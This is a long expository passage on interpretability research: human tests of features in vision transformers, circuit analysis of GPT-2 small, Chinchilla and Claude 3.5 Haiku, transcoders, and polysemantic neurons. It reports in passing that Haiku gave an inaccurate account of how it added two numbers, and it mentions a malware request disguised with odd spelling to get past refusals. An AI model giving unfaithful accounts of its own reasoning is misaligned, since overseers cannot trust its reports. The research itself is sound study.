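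In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the test where people choose between two images. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what a neuron responds to. People should then have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out an image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

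In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 beat this transformer by 83% to 80%. But the transformer scored about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 scored about 23 above its own. The flaw is large enough to hide or reverse small differences between models, so the 2023 study is weak evidence that the training objective makes no difference. The automated score probably has the same flaw, since it also compares test images with weakly activating examples.

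### A test on CLIP and DINO features

Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which participants could not reach an answer by ruling out a second image. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature, along with nine photographs and maps of where the feature is active in them. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence.

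The study used six vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. Five had the same basic size, and the sixth, trained with labels, was smaller. For each network, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation to separate its features. For each of 559 photographs, they then tested the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

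| Network | Training | Clicks (chance is 50) | Match between description and images (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

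The labelled ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures. This is the best evidence so far for Boge's idea that labels connect a network to concepts people already have. The evidence is limited, because people did far better than chance on every network, and CLIP and DINOv3 came very close to the smaller labelled network in the clicking test.

Training with captions does not explain the differences in score among the foundation models. Two scored about 80 in the clicking test and two scored about 71, and each pair contains one model trained with captions and one trained without. The scores of DINOv2 and DINOv3, both trained without labels or text, differ by more than the scores of CLIP and ViT-B, which was trained with labels.

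What did go with high scores was *locality*, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image. For a map of n pixels with activity xᵢ at each, the researchers measured it as

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, H is 1 if all the activity is in one of them, about 0.59 if it is spread equally over two, and 0 if it is spread equally over all four. Across the six networks, locality correlated at 0.91 with success at clicking. Part of this could come from the task, since it is easier to point to something that is in one place, but locality also correlated at 0.99 with how well people's descriptions matched the images. DINOv3's training was designed to encourage local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2. If so, modifying a training objective that uses no labels recovered much of the difference.

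Networks whose features group things broadly as people do, for example by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, also tended to score higher. Training on labels might encourage such grouping, because labels are human categories. But six networks are too few to separate the effect of this grouping from that of locality.

Six networks are also too few to support the paper's claim that interpretability is unrelated to performance. The correlation between how well descriptions matched and accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant in such a small sample. In the automated survey of 835 models, more accurate classifiers were harder to interpret, while Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors did better on a new task. These studies measured different things, and none of them settles whether greater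 accuracy makes networks harder to interpret.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last for clicks and agreement. This is a reason for caution about studies where researchers judge by eye whether a neuron makes sense.

### Neurons for Spider-Man and for Brazil

Much of what we know about individual CLIP neurons comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which examined CLIP models whose image networks are convolutional. One neuron responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists described a similar cell in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects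 people's faces does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, and could not yet interpret the other 6%. The OpenAI group had found the last layer of InceptionV1 far less interpretable. The captions may not explain the difference, because CLIP's image network also had a newer architecture, and Cammarata later made InceptionV1's last layer readable by changing only its architecture.

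Broad concepts like these are easier to name than curves at a given orientation, but harder to define exactly. The name "Spider-Man" is short and covers images that have almost no pixels in common, but the neuron also responds to other characters from the films and comics, and one can't tell from the name where its responses stop. Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 images by hand to study a neuron for Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him, but it also responded, more weakly, to people he had worked with, such as Mike Pence. A researcher can turn a drawing of a curve by ten degrees and predict roughly how far a curve neuron's activation will fall, but there is no such scale for how closely a picture is associated with Trump.

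A name based on the images that activate a neuron most strongly can also miss most of what the neuron does. One neuron responds most strongly to the flags and names of African countries, but at medium activations, which are much more common, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity.

The results of Colin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for CLIP (0.440) than for the ViT-B trained with labels (0.519). Those features came from a different CLIP model, and from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

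Even a loose description of what neurons respond to can be useful for prediction. If CLIP neurons respond to written words as well as objects, writing on an object should change how CLIP classifies it. When OpenAI researchers overlaid the word "iPod" several times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. They also describe a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

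Some of what CLIP has learned does not correspond to any single neuron. According to OpenAI, CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. CLIP also represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than one neuron each.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, looked for such concepts in both CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP they found a feature that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another CLIP feature responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The DINOv2 feature most similar to the Brazil one responds most strongly to lamps.

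They attribute the difference to language. This makes sense, since a flag and a pavement look nothing alike, but captions for both may contain the word "Brazil". But they searched by hand, so they could have missed such a feature in DINOv2, or a combination of features that serves the same function.

### Changing features to see what happens

All these scores measure whether people can tell what a feature responds to, not whether it affects the network's answers. Stevens and colleagues tested that by intervention. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activation x as a sum of features, with some error e left over. The researchers changed the strength of one feature, computed the new sum x̂′, and put back the error so that nothing else would change:

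x′ = x̂′ + e

They then ran the rest of the computation on x′. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 changed the labels on the sandy parts of a beach from "sand" to "earth" and "water", without meaningfully affecting the rest of the image.

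So the method works whether or not a network learned from text. However, the evidence consists of chosen examples, and the changes were made near the end of each network, where little computation remains. DINOv2 also has no output called "sand", so the researchers had to train a classifier on labelled images to produce one. The experiment therefore explains the answers of DINOv2 and that classifier together. A full explanation of DINOv2 alone would have to account for outputs that have no names.

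Networks trained in different ways also share features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single set of features to describe DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. At each training step, they converted the activations of one randomly chosen network into features, then tried to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from those features. The shared features included colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds, and the features used by all three networks tended to be more important. DINOv2 also had some features that the others lacked.

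This suggests that an explanation of one network could partly carry over to another trained with a different objective. It does not show how much would carry over, because the training procedure is biased towards finding features that work for all three networks.

### What else differs between these networks

The biggest confound is the training data. CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO models learned from far larger and more varied collections of images than ImageNet. Colin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to "foundation-style pretraining", because models trained with and without captions both had them. But these models also share broad training data, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Bommasani and colleagues' argument gives us reason to suspect the data, because a network that learns about more things may need more mechanisms.

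The tests may also favour the labelled networks. Colin and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and chose the features that mattered most for sorting those photographs into ImageNet's classes, which is the kind of task labelled networks learn to do. CLIP's features for Spider-Man or Brazil would rarely matter for this task, so the study probably left out many of the features that distinguish CLIP.

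Captions also complicate the comparison because they are a form of supervision. People wrote them, and a caption such as "a beagle asleep on a sofa" contains a label along with much else. CLIP is therefore closer to a labelled classifier with a very large, untidy set of classes than to a network that learned from images alone. Goh and colleagues also looked at a version of CLIP that had learned to write captions instead of matching them to images, and its features seemed "pretty similar". The similarity was only an impression, but it hints that the captions matter more than the particular loss.

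Architecture and size are easier to control. The 2026 study used six transformers of nearly the same design, and five were the same size. The larger labelled network scored 86.0 in the clicking test, and the smaller one scored 80.3. Size seems to have helped here, but one pair of networks is weak evidence, and nobody has repeated the comparison at larger sizes.

A clean experiment would use one set of images, each with both a class label and a caption. Researchers would train the same architecture, at the same size and for the same number of steps, to predict the label, to match the caption, or to match another view of the image. They would also need to crop and alter the images in the same way for all three objectives, because DINO's training depends on these changes and they could affect the features by themselves. Repeating the training with several random seeds for each objective would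 show how much the results vary by chance.

They would then repeat all of this with a larger and more varied collection. Most existing comparisons are between networks trained with labels on narrow data and networks trained with other objectives on broad data. Training a network with labels on broad data, and a DINO network on ImageNet alone, would show whether the difference in objective or the difference in data matters.

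The choice of features to test should not depend on any one network's training task. Researchers could sample them at random from those that are active on a separate set of photographs. People would then describe each feature and use the description to predict the effect of altering the image or suppressing the feature. For the DINO networks, they could predict which other images the network represents as similar, a test that requires no labels.

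## Circuits in GPT-2 small, Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku

That kind of comparison is not yet possible for language models, because none has a counterpart of the same size and design that was trained on labelled data. Researchers have instead tried the methods that explained small networks on larger and larger language models. Three studies did this with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Chinchilla (70 billion) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. All three models first learned to predict the next token. In each, the researchers found mechanisms that passed intervention tests, but the explanations became more complicated and covered less of what the model does.

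### How GPT-2 small picks a name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total at each token's position, and the model computes its logits from the final total.

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the position that receives information, and another called a key at each earlier position it could read from. The better a key matches the query, the more the head *attends* to that key's position, meaning that it gives more weight to the information there.

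*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The sentences were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. One can find the answer by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. Its logit for the right name was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on this kind of sentence is 79.7%.

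Wang and colleagues searched for the responsible heads by working backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. They then reran the original sentence, replacing what one head sends to the logits with what it had sent in the second run and keeping the other heads as they were. If Mary's lead shrank, that head had contributed to it directly. They repeated this for the paths leading into the heads they had just found, and continued towards the input. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

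| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word that followed "John" last time, which also signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
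| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support the main roles. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy the names they attend to by calculating what each of the three would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

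They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by constructing sentences in which either the repeated name or its position was misleading. The heads transmit both the name and its position, but mostly the position, a detail that nobody could have learned from the model's answers.

### Testing the circuit

The researchers then tested the whole circuit by ablating every head outside it. They replaced each of these heads' activations with its average over sentences that had unrelated names. This removes information about the particular names but keeps what all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The lead of the right name fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10:

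faithfulness = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

However, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. Someone relying on this ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. A researcher has to disable the backups as well to see what the name movers normally contribute.

The backup heads also show why a good faithfulness score is not enough, since a circuit could reproduce the behaviour and still omit heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. Both did when they removed heads at random or a group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, by up to 3.09,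 or 87% of the original lead. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads fell only 0.1 short of the full model's lead, so faithfulness alone was no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. In small networks that compute "exclusive or", several circuits likewise passed the same test.

The account led to a correct prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs almost unexplained, although the model cannot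 do the task if all the MLPs after the first are missing.

### A score that depends on the method

The 87% figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure. Wang's group had ablated whole heads, which affects everything that receives their output. Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which better matches the description of the circuit. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they took the replacement activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

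The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores for this circuit. Their method also doesn't show how widely scores vary between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

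Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that information to pass the test. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information. They confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs instead of trained. Three automatic search methods seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the search.

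The 87% figure therefore does not measure how much of the behaviour people understand. The criticism is less of a problem for the account of what particular heads do, because the copying test and the sentences with two Marys do not depend on the faithfulness score.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tests whether circuit analysis works on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The paper studies how the model answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

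The researchers could not have studied this in a small model. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about 25% of the time, no better than guessing, while the largest version scored 68%. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. The rarity of such questions in the training text may explain this better than the difficulty of the task.

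Many of the existing methods also worked on this model. Because the outputs of the heads and MLPs are added together, a single run is enough to calculate how much each one adds directly to the logit of each answer letter. Only 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. Patching the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on a second question with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's accuracy, measured against the first question's letter.

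If the question asks for the capital of Germany and option C is Berlin, heads called content gatherers carry information from the word "Berlin" to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the label C and raise its logit. But some other heads attend almost entirely to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the MLPs favour one or two letters.

Lieberum and colleagues had less success describing what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making performance worse. In one of the heads, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that these dimensions represent "Nth item in a list", so that the head attends to, say, the third item whatever its label. As expected, removing the introduction to the question or changing the punctuation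 made no real difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The description "Nth item in a list" is therefore partly right, but the heads also depend on the particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote out their account as a short computer program, but noted that it would not predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Other results puzzled them too. For example, the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond.

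By design, the study also left out the harder part of the behaviour, which is how Chinchilla arrives at the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It covered only how the model turns an answer into a letter.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, since one MLP can do many unrelated jobs. Anthropic's researchers wanted smaller units for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they considered too many single neurons polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used *transcoders* instead.

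A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and predicts its output y in two steps:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)
ŷ = W₂z + b₂

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, f is a non-linear function that sets weak activations to zero, and ŷ is the predicted output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error ‖ŷ − y‖², with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from them, so it can replace the MLP in the computation. In the *cross-layer* version that Anthropic used, a feature receives input at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

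Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The 50% figure is for the small model only. Haiku's transcoder had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model's.

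Small errors in this replacement model add up from layer to layer, so to study a particular prompt, the researchers instead build a *local replacement model*, which adds an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong. If an MLP would have contributed 10 to some activation and the features supply 8, the error term supplies the other 2. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the researchers added whatever the features missed.

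The result is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight between them in the local replacement model. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input.

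The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program removes the weakest nodes and links, and a person groups similar features by hand. This is an example of Søgaard's trade-off between brevity and accuracy. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining features account for. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

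### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The other is a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", as would be expected if the model had memorised that the two go together.

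The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku answered with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer. Similar swaps worked for some places that are not US states, although the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

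Evidence of this kind would count against Tan and Liu's claim that no explanation short enough to follow can be faithful to a foundation model. The explanation "Haiku finds the state, then the state's capital" is short and correctly predicts the effect of a change. But it explains only one answer, and it leaves out the shortcut and much else behind that answer.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Its attribution graph has two main routes. One uses approximate sizes and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that route, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 should be 95.

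The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, say p(a) and q(b). Whatever p and q are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature meant to detect sums of 5 adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and activates when this score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate it. Their two scores add up to the same amount as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs must activate it too. No such feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers in one step.

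Interventions mostly confirmed the two routes. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the approximate one mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

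When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. The model's explanation of its own computation therefore needs the same tests as an explanation from anyone else.

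The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 used a few frequencies for every pair of numbers. Haiku's method looks less tidy, although Ameisen and colleagues note that Kantamneni and Tegmark found periodic representations of numbers in language models, consistent with the Clock. Haiku's features could be a different description of a similar method.

Haiku also uses the feature for 6 and 9 when it hasn't been asked to add. In a list of references, the feature helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This partly answers Bommasani and colleagues' "one model–many models" question, since one component performs the same function in very different texts.

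Addition is one of the few topics that allow a complete check, because a researcher can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Even there, the group made mistakes. Based on examples of ordinary text, they first thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

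The method's most serious omission is attention. It fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows the information a head moved but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The earlier study of individual heads in Chinchilla did better on this part of the problem, since it at least explained how information about the right answer reaches the letter.

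Error terms can also hide the whole mechanism behind a response. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but they could not trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the disguised words was an error term. Graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases in which the model gives an answer because something has switched a feature off. Features can also be too specific. For 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all 12.

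A more serious concern is that a transcoder might produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The cross-layer design may contribute to these differences. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer had a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features activating one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which is easier to read but wrong if Haiku passes the signal from layer to layer. A February 2026 post on the forum site GreaterWrong argues that the training of cross-layer transcoders encourages unfaithful circuits.

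Researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Tassis and Crovella (2026) trace the signals that make a head attend to a particular token from a single run of the model, without a replacement model or patching. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders and attribution graphs to models that generate images. In one such model, the researchers used graphs to choose which features to change to correct a colour the model produces by default. This worked more often than choosing features that are active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures.

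### What grew with size

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | Not published |
| Behaviour explained | Choosing between two names in 15 kinds of sentence | Turning an answer into a letter, on six topics | One prompt at a time |
| Units | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLPs | Transcoder features |
| Number of parts | 26 | 45, for the last stage only | About 235 active per token, from 30 million |
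| Main measure of success | 87% of the lead, by one method | 45 parts recover most of the accuracy | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Main omissions | MLPs | How the model knows the answer | Attention patterns and error terms |

From GPT-2 small to Chinchilla to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanations have more parts and apply to less. The GPT-2 explanation covers any pair of names in its 15 templates. The Dallas graph covers one sentence, although swapping in other places suggests that it extends to similar ones. The task explained in GPT-2 small is also very simple, yet the explanation involves 26 heads, 18% of the model's total.

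But the studies differ in more than model size. They use different units, and the 26 heads would become many more parts if divided into features. They also use different tasks and measures of success, so the difference between two rows' figures doesn't isolate the effect of size. Anthropic post-trained Haiku as an assistant and has not disclosed its size, so Haiku may not be larger than Chinchilla.

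Comparisons within a single study are more informative, but their results are mixed. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, but some of them attended to neither name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's but nearly twice the error. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models, so more computing power could remove some of it.

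However, Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for their addition example because its patterns were clearer than the smaller model's. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more features between languages than the smaller model does, so one explanation can cover the same idea in English, French and Chinese.

### One family of models at five sizes

The best evidence on the effect of size comes from models in a single family, which differ less in other ways. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders to trace circuits in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters.

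The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun that will follow. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the others were in between.

In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features' activations by five greatly improved its choices, but doing the same to random features did not help. Both interventions also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article. When these models failed, far fewer of the features were active.

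The same method worked across the larger models, and the mechanism was better developed in the largest one. For this task, a bigger model was no harder to explain. But the task is very small, and even in the successful cases these features accounted for only a modest share of the total influence on the answer.

The results for rhyme were different. Lindsey and colleagues had found that after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before it began the next line, and that these features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. The larger Qwen-3 models could rhyme more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found that these models seldom planned far ahead. The explanation of how Haiku writes a couplet therefore does not carry over to these models, even though they also learned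 by predicting the next token.

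## Neurons in small and large language models

Anthropic's researchers built their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from transcoder features because they considered too many of its neurons polysemantic. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and others at Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, people can understand the parts of a model with billions of parameters individually, but a reply from late November suggests that understanding how the parts work together gets harder as models grow.

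### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the superposition hypothesis its best-known form. In the paper's ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Superposition would explain why real neurons can respond to several things.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them the directions

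A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the units hold the values 1 and 0. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies these values by the numbers in the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as only 0.5. The scheme works well when the features seldom occur together, but the first unit responds to all three.

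Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did with an image network, also makes every neuron respond to a mixture of features, even if the layer stores no more features than it has neurons.

Interpretability scores for language model neurons were discouraging in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity*, part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a one-layer transformer, which it called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Cammarata recalls that the model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that he started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

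Size does not explain the first of these scores well, because few language models are smaller than the one that received it. Training on labels does not guarantee readable neurons either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

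### The two poles of a neuron

Neurons in many recent language models work differently from the simple kind that turns negative sums into zero. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called *gate* and *up*, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the gate is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 if up is 2 and −5.7 if up is −2. If the gate is −3, SiLU gives −0.14, so the activation is close to zero. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the model's running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A strong negative activation therefore pushes the running total in the opposite direction from a positive one and may have a different function. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations as the neuron's two *poles*.

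In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

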